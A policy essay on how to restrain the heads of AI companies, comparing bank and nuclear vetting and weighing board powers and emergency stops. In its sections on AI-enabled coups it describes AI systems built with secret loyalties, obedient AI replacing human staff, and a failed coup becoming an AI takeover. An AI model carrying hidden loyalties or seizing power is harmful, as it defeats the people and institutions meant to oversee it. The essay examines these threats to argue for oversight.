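In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

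On this view, the head of an AI company matters in the same way as the head of a large electricity company. A board should want someone honest and competent, but an extra standard that cost $50 billion would be hard to justify, because hospitals, banks and regulators would have time to notice a bad product and limit the damage. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so even if one executive were restrained, many other people could still do harm with similar systems.

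Founder control would then matter mainly to shareholders and competition authorities. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor, writes that it is normal for a new technology to produce monopolies that governments have to deal with, as they did with Standard Oil. Kapoor and colleagues would centre outside oversight on resilience. A power grid that can survive a cyberattack is safer no matter which company's model the attacker used or who runs that company.

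A "normal" technology can still be harmful. Thompson's examples include coal mining and meatpacking, which were chaotic until safety rules were established, and miners died before then. An AI company can also release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, which no coal company could do.

The view would be much harder to defend if AI began to improve itself with little human help. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and are testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The researchers see AI improving very fast at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

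### If the harm is severe but bounded

Other people expect AI to cause disasters on the scale of a pandemic or a financial crisis, but not to end civilisation. Altman's October remark about accepting "some bad things" seems to concern milder harms than these disasters. The harms that OpenAI's framework calls severe are closer to what these people expect.

Society can survive a bounded disaster and learn from it, so the power to dismiss a chief executive is especially useful. Directors who see how an executive handled one serious incident can act before the next. They should look for someone with experience of hazardous work, who reports problems early and doesn't punish the people who find them. A founder whom nobody can remove is dangerous here because he or she can keep making the same mistake. That is a good reason for a sunset clause, or at least for letting the board dismiss the chief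 executive without the founder's consent.

The expected losses are also large enough to justify a regulator, although perhaps not one that approves every release. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises that body and can step in if it fails. No government agency has that role for the AI companies' body.

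Austin objects to Altman's remark mainly because nobody elected him to make this trade. In one poll she cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development. The cost-benefit calculation can't resolve her objection, because it adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who agreed to them. If a release gained OpenAI's shareholders $100 billion and cost strangers $50 billion, the total would be positive, but the strangers could still object that they never agreed to the loss.

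### If superintelligence is coming

Some researchers expect AI systems to far exceed human ability at almost everything fairly soon. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. The resulting systems would be so capable that arguments about institutional bottlenecks would no longer apply. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how this might happen. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

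If they are right, the loss belongs near the bottom of the table and even a tiny fall in risk is worth $50 billion. Even someone who gave only a 2% chance to stakes of $3,400 trillion would count them as $68 trillion, enough for a 0.1-percentage-point fall in risk to justify the cost. But a 2% chance of enormous benefits would also count heavily against the standard if it gave up much of them.

Dismissing a chief executive after a disaster is less useful here than in the bounded case, because there may be no second disaster to prevent. The right person has to be in charge beforehand, which seems to make character matter most. But expecting such a large impact also leads to an argument that choosing the right person can't solve the problem.

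### Why no one's character would be enough

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They worry about heads of government and military commanders as well as the leaders of AI companies.

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him or her, and would then no longer need other people's support.
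- The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. An army might buy robots that passed every test and later took part in a coup.
- A few people inside a company or a government could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design until nobody could resist them.

If any of this is possible, even a very good test of character would fail too often. Suppose a test picks trustworthy people 99% of the time. With five leading companies, the chance that at least one has an untrustworthy head is about 5%, and the chance of ever having one grows as the companies replace their chief executives. People also change, sometimes because they hold great power. A trustworthy chief executive could be blackmailed, or deceived by a subordinate who controls how the models are trained. Even someone who took power with the best intentions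 would rule people who had never agreed to it.

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and dictatorship, traces the question of how to check power from Plato and Aristotle to Locke and Madison. Constitutions limit what all presidents may do because nobody knows in advance which ones will be bad.

Amodei comes close to accepting the argument as it applies to his own job. He lists AI companies among the possible abusers of powerful AI, below authoritarian governments, and writes that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task" of governing them. He points out that such governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud.

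Founder control looks worst under this expectation because it gives one person, or a few, secure control of the company that builds the system. Giving every share an equal vote wouldn't help much, because the investors who gained control could still appoint a chief executive with the same power over the company's models. The remedy has to limit what anyone at the company can do with the models. Outside oversight is essential, but no single government should hold all of it, since a government could stage a coup too. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and AI companies to share access to their best systems with several outside parties.

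### When AI replaces the staff

An executive who wants to do something plainly wrong at a large company currently needs many people's help. Engineers have to change the code, managers have to assign the work, and lawyers and accountants have to ignore it. Any of them could refuse, resign or call a journalist.

Suppose that n people have to take part, and each has an independent chance r of refusing or exposing the plan. The chance that none of them does is

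(1 − r)^n

If r is only 1%, a plan that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of getting past all of them, while a plan that needs ten has a 90% chance. An executive who can replace 490 of the 500 with AI is therefore much less likely to be stopped, even without breaking a law or changing any rule about who controls the company.

Employees don't decide independently, because they share a culture, fear for their jobs, and in many cases own stock. They also sometimes use their power to protect the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. So the formula exaggerates how much safer a large staff makes a company, but a larger staff does make it safer. The same reasoning applies to directors. A board needs somebody inside the company who knows what is going on and is willing to talk.

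AI systems might refuse too. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model, Claude, counts an illegitimate seizure of power by the company or its employees among the most catastrophic outcomes. Claude is not supposed to support people inside Anthropic who try to bypass the company's official processes for training or deploying it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage from the constitution that compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

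A model that reliably behaved this way could be a better check than employees who depend on their salaries. But copies of one model are likely to respond in the same way, unlike soldiers, who each have their own conscience. If the training failed, or someone had tampered with it, all the copies could fail together. The company also writes the rules the model follows. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, because a second draft on questions this difficult is bound to need changes. He is probably right, but while the rules are easy to change, Claude's refusals protect the public only as long as the people in charge of its training want them to. That is why Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to look for secret loyalties.

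### Could an AI company really seize power?

One objection is that, as Amodei notes, AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Rival companies with similar models would also have strong reasons to resist. This objection seems right for the near future, but it is weaker if self-improving AI gives one company a lead that nobody else can close, or if the army already relies on that company's systems.

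People who expect institutions to set the pace of AI's impact would add that a model can't produce a robot army until someone builds the factories. That should give outsiders time to notice. But hacking and persuasion don't require factories, and outsiders will notice only if they have some idea of what the company is doing.

Another objection, from a commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, is that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to take power, with few humans left to control them, which would make it very easy for those systems to take power for themselves. The danger to their own lives might deter cautious plotters, but it won't deter overconfident ones. A failed human coup could then turn into an AI takeover, so even people who worry only about an AI takeover have a reason to care about executives.

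None of this proves that an AI-enabled coup is likely, but even a small chance is enough for the argument, because the loss might be permanent. The argument also depends on oversight being able to reduce that chance, and the evidence for this comes mostly from analogies with governments and armies.

### Measures worth taking on any of these views

Cheap measures can be worth taking even if the stakes are modest. A $10 million measure would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 100,000. Most people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on such measures, and some have.

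In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* co-authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* co-authors' median estimates for AI that could do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper, ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon, and accepted that their view would have failed if it arrived within a decade. All five nevertheless wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believed their systems were safe. They also wanted independent auditors to test models during training as well as at the end, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what the companies were doing.

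They also agreed that rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret. The AI 2027 group worries that secrecy could hide the approach of superintelligence from everyone who might want to slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such rapid improvement will happen, but secrecy would also keep hospitals and banks from preparing for more ordinary risks. Both groups could therefore support the same rule without changing their views.

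Competition is less of an obstacle to publishing information than to pausing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each company name the person responsible for every major decision, and publish a map of who can stop what and who can override them. They also suggest that it report how long each new model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If the checking keeps falling behind, the company is starting on new systems before it understands the old ones. None of this reveals how a model works or requires a company to slow down, so a company could start without waiting for its rivals, though it would face some embarrassing questions and its lawyers would probably object.

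People disagree more about expensive measures. Taking away a founder's votes, or giving a regulator a veto over every release, could easily cost billions. Someone who expects institutions to determine how quickly AI changes society might reasonably reject both measures, while someone who expects superintelligence might think both are too weak.

A useful and much less demanding precaution is to limit what one person can do with a company's own AI. Amodei suggests that companies publicly commit not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways. A company could require two people to approve any change to what its most capable models are trained to do, and log those models' instructions where the chief executive couldn't erase them. That would restore a little of the protection that disappears when AI replaces staff. Even someone who thinks talk of coups is absurd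 should want these limits, for the same reason banks don't let one employee approve a large transfer alone.

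## Could AI executives be vetted as bank and nuclear executives are?

A British bank needs approval from two regulators before it can appoint a chief executive, whereas OpenAI's board can appoint one without asking any government. Britain tightened its rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when taxpayers rescued several banks and hardly anyone who had run them faced punishment. A fit-and-proper test, in which a regulator checks a senior person's honesty, competence and conflicts of interest, would be the most direct way to hold the heads of AI companies to a higher standard.

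### How Britain approves a bank's chief executive

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. For a chief executive it works roughly like this:

1. The bank checks the candidate itself. It collects references from earlier employers, looks for criminal convictions and decides whether it thinks the person is fit for the job.
2. It applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which watches over the soundness of banks. The PRA needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which watches how they behave. The law gives regulators three months to decide, but they now aim for two, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).
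3. The bank also submits a statement of responsibilities, listing what the candidate will answer for. If the job changes significantly, the FCA requires the bank to revise the statement immediately.
4. The regulators assess the candidate. The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* gives the most important considerations as honesty, integrity and reputation, then competence and capability, then financial soundness.
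5. Once in the job, the executive must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in his or her area, a duty that Skillcast's *SMCR compliance guide* describes. Regulators can fine or ban executives who fail to.

The burden of proof shifts to regulators once an executive is in the job. Regulators may approve a candidate only if they are satisfied that the person is fit, so doubt counts against the candidate. To punish a serving executive, they have to prove that the person failed to meet the required standard.

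In 2023, for example, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers then couldn't use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had failed to ensure that TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. An AI executive who approved a release after asking too few questions about the safety tests would be in much the same position.

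### Few refusals and fewer fines

When the PRA reviewed the regime in 2020, it had not formally rejected any applicants. According to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, the PRA explained that regulators hint strongly when a candidate is unsuitable, and the bank can then withdraw the application. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* says the PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and approved 1,146. Some of the others were presumably still awaiting a decision, so outsiders can't tell how many were withdrawn after a hint. The PRA interviewed only about 5% of applicants.

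Banks reported very little misconduct by the people they had appointed. The PRA had approved about 7,850 senior managers and received 16 notifications about their behaviour in four and a half years, which it called "modest". MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* (2020) found that the FCA opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine over the same period.

That fine was for Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague. Regulators fined him about £640,000 in 2018 but let him keep his job. In 2019 he approved a letter to the FCA that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA decided to ban him from senior jobs in finance, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The system did eventually punish a chief executive for misleading his regulator,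 but he had left Barclays long before the end, and the process took nearly six years, in which time an AI company could release a dozen models.

The evidence that the regime changed behaviour comes mostly from the banks. About 95% of the firms in a PRA survey said the regime had a positive effect. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered 120 of about 1,500 firms. The firms also had a reason to answer favourably, since the PRA approves their executives. After ten years, the British government still wants regulators to approve the most important appointments, but in April it announced plans to let banks fill some other senior jobs by just notifying the regulators. It hopes to halve the cost of the regime to firms.

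### The European Central Bank's conditions

The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses directors and top managers at the largest banks in the euro area. It considers each person's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, independence of mind and time available for the job, and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills. JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments* sets out these criteria.

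In 2025 banks sent the ECB 1,672 cases. The ECB found some cause for concern in about 41% of its assessments, most often about candidates' available time, experience or conflicts of interest. Elon Musk, who runs both SpaceX and Tesla, would face hard questions about his available time. About 9% of decisions came with formal conditions, obligations or recommendations. Banks withdrew 30 candidates after the ECB raised serious doubts, less than 2% of those they had put forward.

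So the ECB changes the terms of an appointment much more often than it prevents one. Similar conditions could be useful for an AI company. A regulator could require a chief executive to sell an investment that creates a conflict of interest, or to give up one of two other jobs. Conditions would help much less with a candidate whose main fault was dishonesty, since a regulator can't make someone truthful by requiring it.

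### Accounts, secrets and reactors

The United States doesn't vet the heads of ordinary listed companies, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that the report contains no material falsehood as far as they know, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in financial controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

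Congress passed the act after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose former chief executives said they hadn't known about the false accounts. The first chief executive charged under it, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, offered the same defence. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Claiming ignorance is more embarrassing for an executive who has signed off on the accounts, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew.

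The certificate covers the whole annual report, so Zuckerberg, Musk, Pichai and now Dario Amodei already certify any statements about AI safety in it that are important enough to affect the value of the shares. Altman doesn't, because OpenAI hasn't listed. A law could extend this by requiring every AI company's chief executive to certify that the company had followed its published safety framework and reported every serious incident it knew of. Officials would have to judge only whether the statement was true and whether the executive had reason to doubt it, not the executive's character.

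Senior managers at American defence contractors do face personal vetting. A company that handles classified work needs a facility clearance, which it normally can't get unless its most senior manager qualifies for access to secrets. Investigators look at foreign ties, debts, drug use and past dishonesty, because these might lead someone to leak secrets or make them vulnerable to blackmail. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). So the government has probably already examined the top management of at least one AI company in some depth. But that vetting assessed whether they could keep secrets, which has little to do with whether they would hold back a dangerous model.

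The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission individually licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls. They take a written exam and an operating test, and they need a medical check. The commission doesn't license the power company's chief executive. It considers whether the company as a whole is technically qualified and how it organises its management, and it can ban individuals from nuclear work for deliberate misconduct.

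Nuclear executives face few tests, so requiring the same ones of AI executives may achieve less than supporters hope. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later banned an engineer for five years over misleading information about earlier inspections. The company's own investigation attributed the failure to managers' focus on production, which no operator's exam could have detected.

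### What American state laws ask of executives

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 impose similar duties. SB 315 also requires independent audits from 2028.

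All three laws put their main duties on the developer, which in practice means the company, and the company pays the fines. None of them has a fit-and-proper test. California doesn't require a named executive to sign the safety framework either. It can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for OpenAI and which Altman wouldn't have to pay himself. An executive who lied about safety might still break other laws, such as those against defrauding investors, but those would help people who own no shares only if investors had been misled too.

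### An imaginary nominee

Suppose an AI company wants Anna Weir as its next chief executive. She owns $400 million of shares in a chip manufacturer and a smaller stake in a builder of data centres, and the AI company buys from both. Five years ago the board of a robotics firm accused her of hiding a failed safety test and asked her to resign, which she did. She says she told the directors everything that mattered, and nobody sued.

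| Question for Weir | Evidence that would count | What the assessor has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does she own, including through funds and family trusts? | Tax returns, share registers, loan agreements | How large a stake is too large |
| Could she stay out of deals with her suppliers? | Contracts, spending plans, records of who approves purchases | Whether a chief executive can avoid decisions about chips |
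| When did she learn that the test had failed? | The test report, its circulation list, dated emails | Whether she understood what she had received |
| What did she tell the board? | Minutes, slides, separate interviews with directors and test staff | Whether she deceived the directors or left out something she thought minor |
| Has she been candid with the assessor? | Her application, compared with the records | Whether any mistakes in it are innocent |

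The investments are the easier problem. If a large order raised the chip manufacturer's value by 10%, Weir would gain $40 million. She couldn't solve this by recusing herself from those decisions, because buying chips is among the most important things an AI company does. The assessor could approve her on condition that she sold the shares within six months.

British regulators seldom use such conditions. A bank can't ask for one, and if the regulators impose one, they must issue formal notices, which can make the candidate look bad. The UK government plans to let banks apply for conditional approval. An AI regulator should be able to accept such applications from the start.

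The accusation is harder to deal with. The FCA may consider a request to resign relevant, depending on the circumstances, and mentions resignations that cast doubt on someone's honesty. The assessor would need the power to demand the robotics firm's papers, since Weir and her old board may well have agreed not to discuss the matter. An email showing that she read the failed result the day before she told directors the tests had gone well would be stronger evidence than the testimony of ten colleagues who disliked her.

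Often there will be no such email. An assessor who asked the same questions about Altman would find no written report from the lawyers who reviewed his dismissal. Weir's former directors might also have wanted someone to blame for the failed test. If the assessor still couldn't decide, under the British rule the doubt would count against Weir. That could be unfair to her, but it is a better rule for the public when the job is this dangerous, as long as an accusation alone isn't enough to create the doubt.

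Assessors would make plenty of mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 candidates are seriously dishonest, and that a test catches three of them but also flags one in ten of the honest candidates. It would flag 12 or 13 people, only three of them dishonest. Any test for something rare has this problem. Bank regulators can learn from their errors because they handle hundreds of cases a year, but an AI regulator might see only one or two new chief executives a year.

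### Who could test for competence?

Experts have no agreed measure of competence in AI safety. They disagree about which dangers are serious, and many of the most knowledgeable people work for AI companies, have worked for them or want to. Regulators can misjudge competence even in an old industry such as banking. In 2010 Britain's previous financial regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with very little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital.

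The ECB's rule about a board's mix of skills suggests a less ambitious test. A chief executive needs to understand the company's risk reports and know what evidence would justify stopping a release. They needn't be a safety researcher if another senior leader is one and can overrule bad technical arguments.

An assessor could test this with a simulated emergency, as the nuclear commission does with reactor operators. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, but didn't grasp its wider significance until July. An assessor could give a nominee logs of similar traffic, a launch planned for Friday and two hours to decide what to do. The exercise would identify nominees who don't know what to ask, though it wouldn't show how they would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

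### Founders already in office

A test for new appointments wouldn't affect Altman, Amodei, Musk or Zuckerberg while they kept their current jobs. It could even protect them, because a board that wanted to dismiss one of them would have to find a successor the regulator would approve, and an ECB assessment takes 113 days on average. In 2023, OpenAI's board reinstated Altman within a week of dismissing him. Any such law would need to let a board appoint a temporary replacement immediately.

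Bank regulators can also reconsider people already in their jobs. The ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026) reminds banks that they must immediately report new facts that might make an executive unsuitable, including investigations and changes in conflicts of interest. A similar rule for AI companies would have given a regulator a reason to look into OpenAI when its directors accused Altman of lacking candour.

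But if a regulator removed Musk from SpaceX, he would still have most of the votes and could choose a loyal successor. European bank supervisors address this problem by also vetting anyone who wants to acquire a large stake in a bank. Three would-be buyers withdrew in 2025 after an unfavourable assessment. Applying that test to a founder who already has control would be much more drastic, because it might force him to sell shares or give up votes, and he would almost certainly sue.

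### Would the companies leave?

Some banks told the British government that its rules on personal accountability put off foreign candidates, especially Americans. AI companies compete even harder for a small number of people, and a good candidate with other offers might not want a stranger reading their old emails.

Bank regulators have great leverage because a bank can't operate without a licence. If Britain alone insisted on vetting the heads of AI companies that sell there, an American company could appoint someone acceptable to the regulator to run its London subsidiary, while the person who decided on releases stayed in San Francisco. The United States is in a much stronger position because, although a founder can move a company's legal home from Delaware to Texas with some paperwork, its researchers, data centres and customers are harder to move. The more serious difficulty is whether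 an American government could be trusted with the power.

### The blacklisting of Anthropic

In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to agree by the 27th, or he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or perhaps use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

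Amodei refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth's department then designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its opinions. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It cited "trust" instead, saying it couldn't rely on a company that was so hostile to it in the press. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic just after declaring it a danger.

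A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026) and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

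The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, since no army wants a supplier whose product might refuse an order during an operation. Lin herself said the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. But it acted against Anthropic as a company, under procurement law, and never claimed the power to decide who should run it.

But a fit-and-proper test would give officials that power, and it would depend on trust, which the two courts couldn't agree about. An official who resented Amodei's public criticism could have called it evidence of poor judgment and declared him unfit. Most companies would find it easier to replace their chief executive than to fight for months in court, so the official might never have to defend the decision.

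### An assessor whom the president can dismiss

Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that any federal AI regulator would be open to political pressure. By his account, the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Senators and the Treasury have proposed AI regulators, but each would depend on an official the president could dismiss at will.

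Gadinis would rather have an independent private body write standards, as one does for accounting, with outside auditors checking that companies follow them. This can be slow, as his own history of accounting shows. Accountants set up an international body in 1973, but the profession ran it until 2001, when it separated from the industry under pressure from the American securities regulator. A private body also can't keep an unsuitable person out of a job unless companies or the law give it that power.

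State governments could also vet AI executives. New York has assigned enforcement of its RAISE Act to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which already vets people who want to run banks there. The president can't dismiss the department's head, but the governor can, so a state test would also need protection against abuse.

British candidates who receive a formal refusal get written reasons and can appeal to a tribunal. An American law could grant the same rights and forbid assessors to consider a nominee's political opinions or criticism of the government. But appeals may not help much once officials invoke national security. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained" and the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil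 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

It would be safer to give officials less to decide. A judge can use documents to check whether a chief executive sold a conflicting investment or signed a false statement about a safety test, but a hostile official could give almost any answer about whether that person has the character to run an AI company.

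## Which board powers would bind a chief executive?

If officials can't safely judge a chief executive's character, directors have to do more to restrain that executive. At every leading AI company, directors already have the legal authority to overrule the chief executive on a release. But they may not learn of a problem in time to act, and they can lose their seats if they confront the chief executive, as happened to directors at OpenAI in 2023.

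Boards could adopt most of the proposed remedies without a new law. But AI companies have tried unusual governance before, and it has often disappointed the people who designed it.

### How companies lose their social aims

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social aims under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies their idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

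The drift can happen even when shareholders aren't greedy. Suppose a company stays out of a profitable but harmful business, and a bidder who plans to enter it offers $110 for shares worth $100. A woman with one share might be willing to pay $1,000 to prevent the harm. But if there is only a one in 10,000 chance that her decision settles the outcome, refusing the offer is worth 10 cents to her, and accepting it is worth $10. She sells, and so do thousands of others who feel the same way. Directors who expect this may enter the harmful business themselves, to keep the share price too high for a bidder. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

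Hart and Zingales suggest that founders write the social aim into the charter, keep extra votes or set up a board like a charitable foundation's. All three take power away from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar, but the Harvard chapter argues that the threat came from "superstakeholders" rather than shareholders. Superstakeholders are employees, suppliers and others who have a large stake in the company's future profits and are hard to replace. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff had no votes on the board but still got Altman reinstated.

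Anthropic's founders now have enough votes to defeat a hostile bidder, but those votes don't protect against pressure from employees who own shares or from Amazon and Google. The Harvard chapter also finds a gap in how the trust's duties could be enforced. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and large enough groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might well sue trustees who had cost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue over a release that was unsafe and profitable.

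Mission drift isn't inevitable. Foundations control many successful European companies, and research cited in the chapter suggests that a mission survives better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's management. OpenAI has very little such separation. Unlike Carlsberg, a Danish brewer controlled by a foundation, it also has to raise tens of billions of dollars to keep up with its rivals, and could be ruined if one of them hired a few hundred of its staff.

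### Legal structure and actual conduct

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared the behavior of three AI developers with their corporate structures. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, while OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations with mission guardians. If these structures mattered much, the three should behave differently when their missions cost them money.

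Lévesque finds that the structures resolve conflicts in much the same way, in favour of financial interest. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary of the findings, says they "cannot withstand financial pressure" and that approaching stock market listings make this worse. Developing AI costs so much that even a fast-growing company needs outside money. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

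Comparing three competing companies can't show how OpenAI would have behaved with an ordinary structure. It might have behaved worse. Companies also sometimes act against their financial interests. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost government business as a result. But nothing on the public record suggests that the trust made Amodei refuse, so the episode is better evidence about him than about the company's structure. A public benefit corporation is allowed to give up money for its mission, but someone still has to choose to do so.

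### What a company should be able to answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper is called *Who Can Say No?*, care less about legal forms than about who can act. By control they mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping would still change the outcome. They want every AI company to answer three questions in public:

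1. Which people at the company have the power to refuse, and who is accountable for going ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to review?

Companies are good at answering questions like these with a page of reassuring prose. An answer therefore has to name the person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that somebody else can measure (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge), and identify a stopping mechanism that people have used or tested in front of independent observers. If a company has never stopped anything, it should say so.

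OpenAI could answer part of the first question fairly well. Zico Kolter chairs its safety committee, the agreement behind the committee's powers dates from October 2025, and the committee has formally asked for two delays. To answer fully, OpenAI would also have to name whoever decided in June to let the tests that reached Hugging Face continue.

The paper discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, and it admits that no theory proves its measures would work. Its main evidence is a list of fifty older mechanisms, from juries to flight recorders. The list shows that people in dangerous occupations keep inventing ways to say no, but not how often they succeed.

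### A name on each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each important decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who made the decision, who overrode any warning and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The company would later add what happened. The record would also have to cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because by the time a model is ready for release, those choices may already have determined whether it will be released.

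A chief executive could introduce such a record now, and a board could insist on it. The record wouldn't stop a determined chief executive from overriding a warning, but it would make it much harder for them to claim later that nobody had given one.

The record could also make people too cautious, or cautious in the wrong way. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge what the decision-maker knew and did at the time, regardless of the result. A chief executive might also get a deputy to sign for a decision that the deputy was not really free to refuse. The board can prevent some of this by listing the decisions for which the chief executive must take personal responsibility.

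### A stop that people have tried

The specialists who test a model now usually advise the person who wants to release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each company with the authority to halt training runs above a set amount of computing, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of AI agents outside a sealed test environment. Whoever held this authority wouldn't report to the chief executive, and a fund supported by all the participating companies would pay the team.

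Amodei and Altman have both promised to let outside evaluators into their companies with the same access as employees. That access will help the evaluators notice problems, but it doesn't let them stop anything. A company would have to sign a contract to give an outsider the power to do that. Its board could create a weaker, internal version of that power by passing a resolution.

A stop authority needs testing, just as a fire alarm does. In a drill that only the observers knew about in advance, the team could order a halt to some running agents and time how long it took. The drill might show that only two engineers know how to stop the agents, or that they call the chief executive for permission first.

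False alarms would be expensive. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, so switching all of it off for two days would waste about $80 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an emergency stop that soon expires unless an independent body extends it, and a fast appeal process for the company.

It is just as likely that nobody would dare to use the stop. The Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A company could also write the conditions for a stop so narrowly that they never applied. The team should therefore have to record decisions not to act as well as decisions to act.

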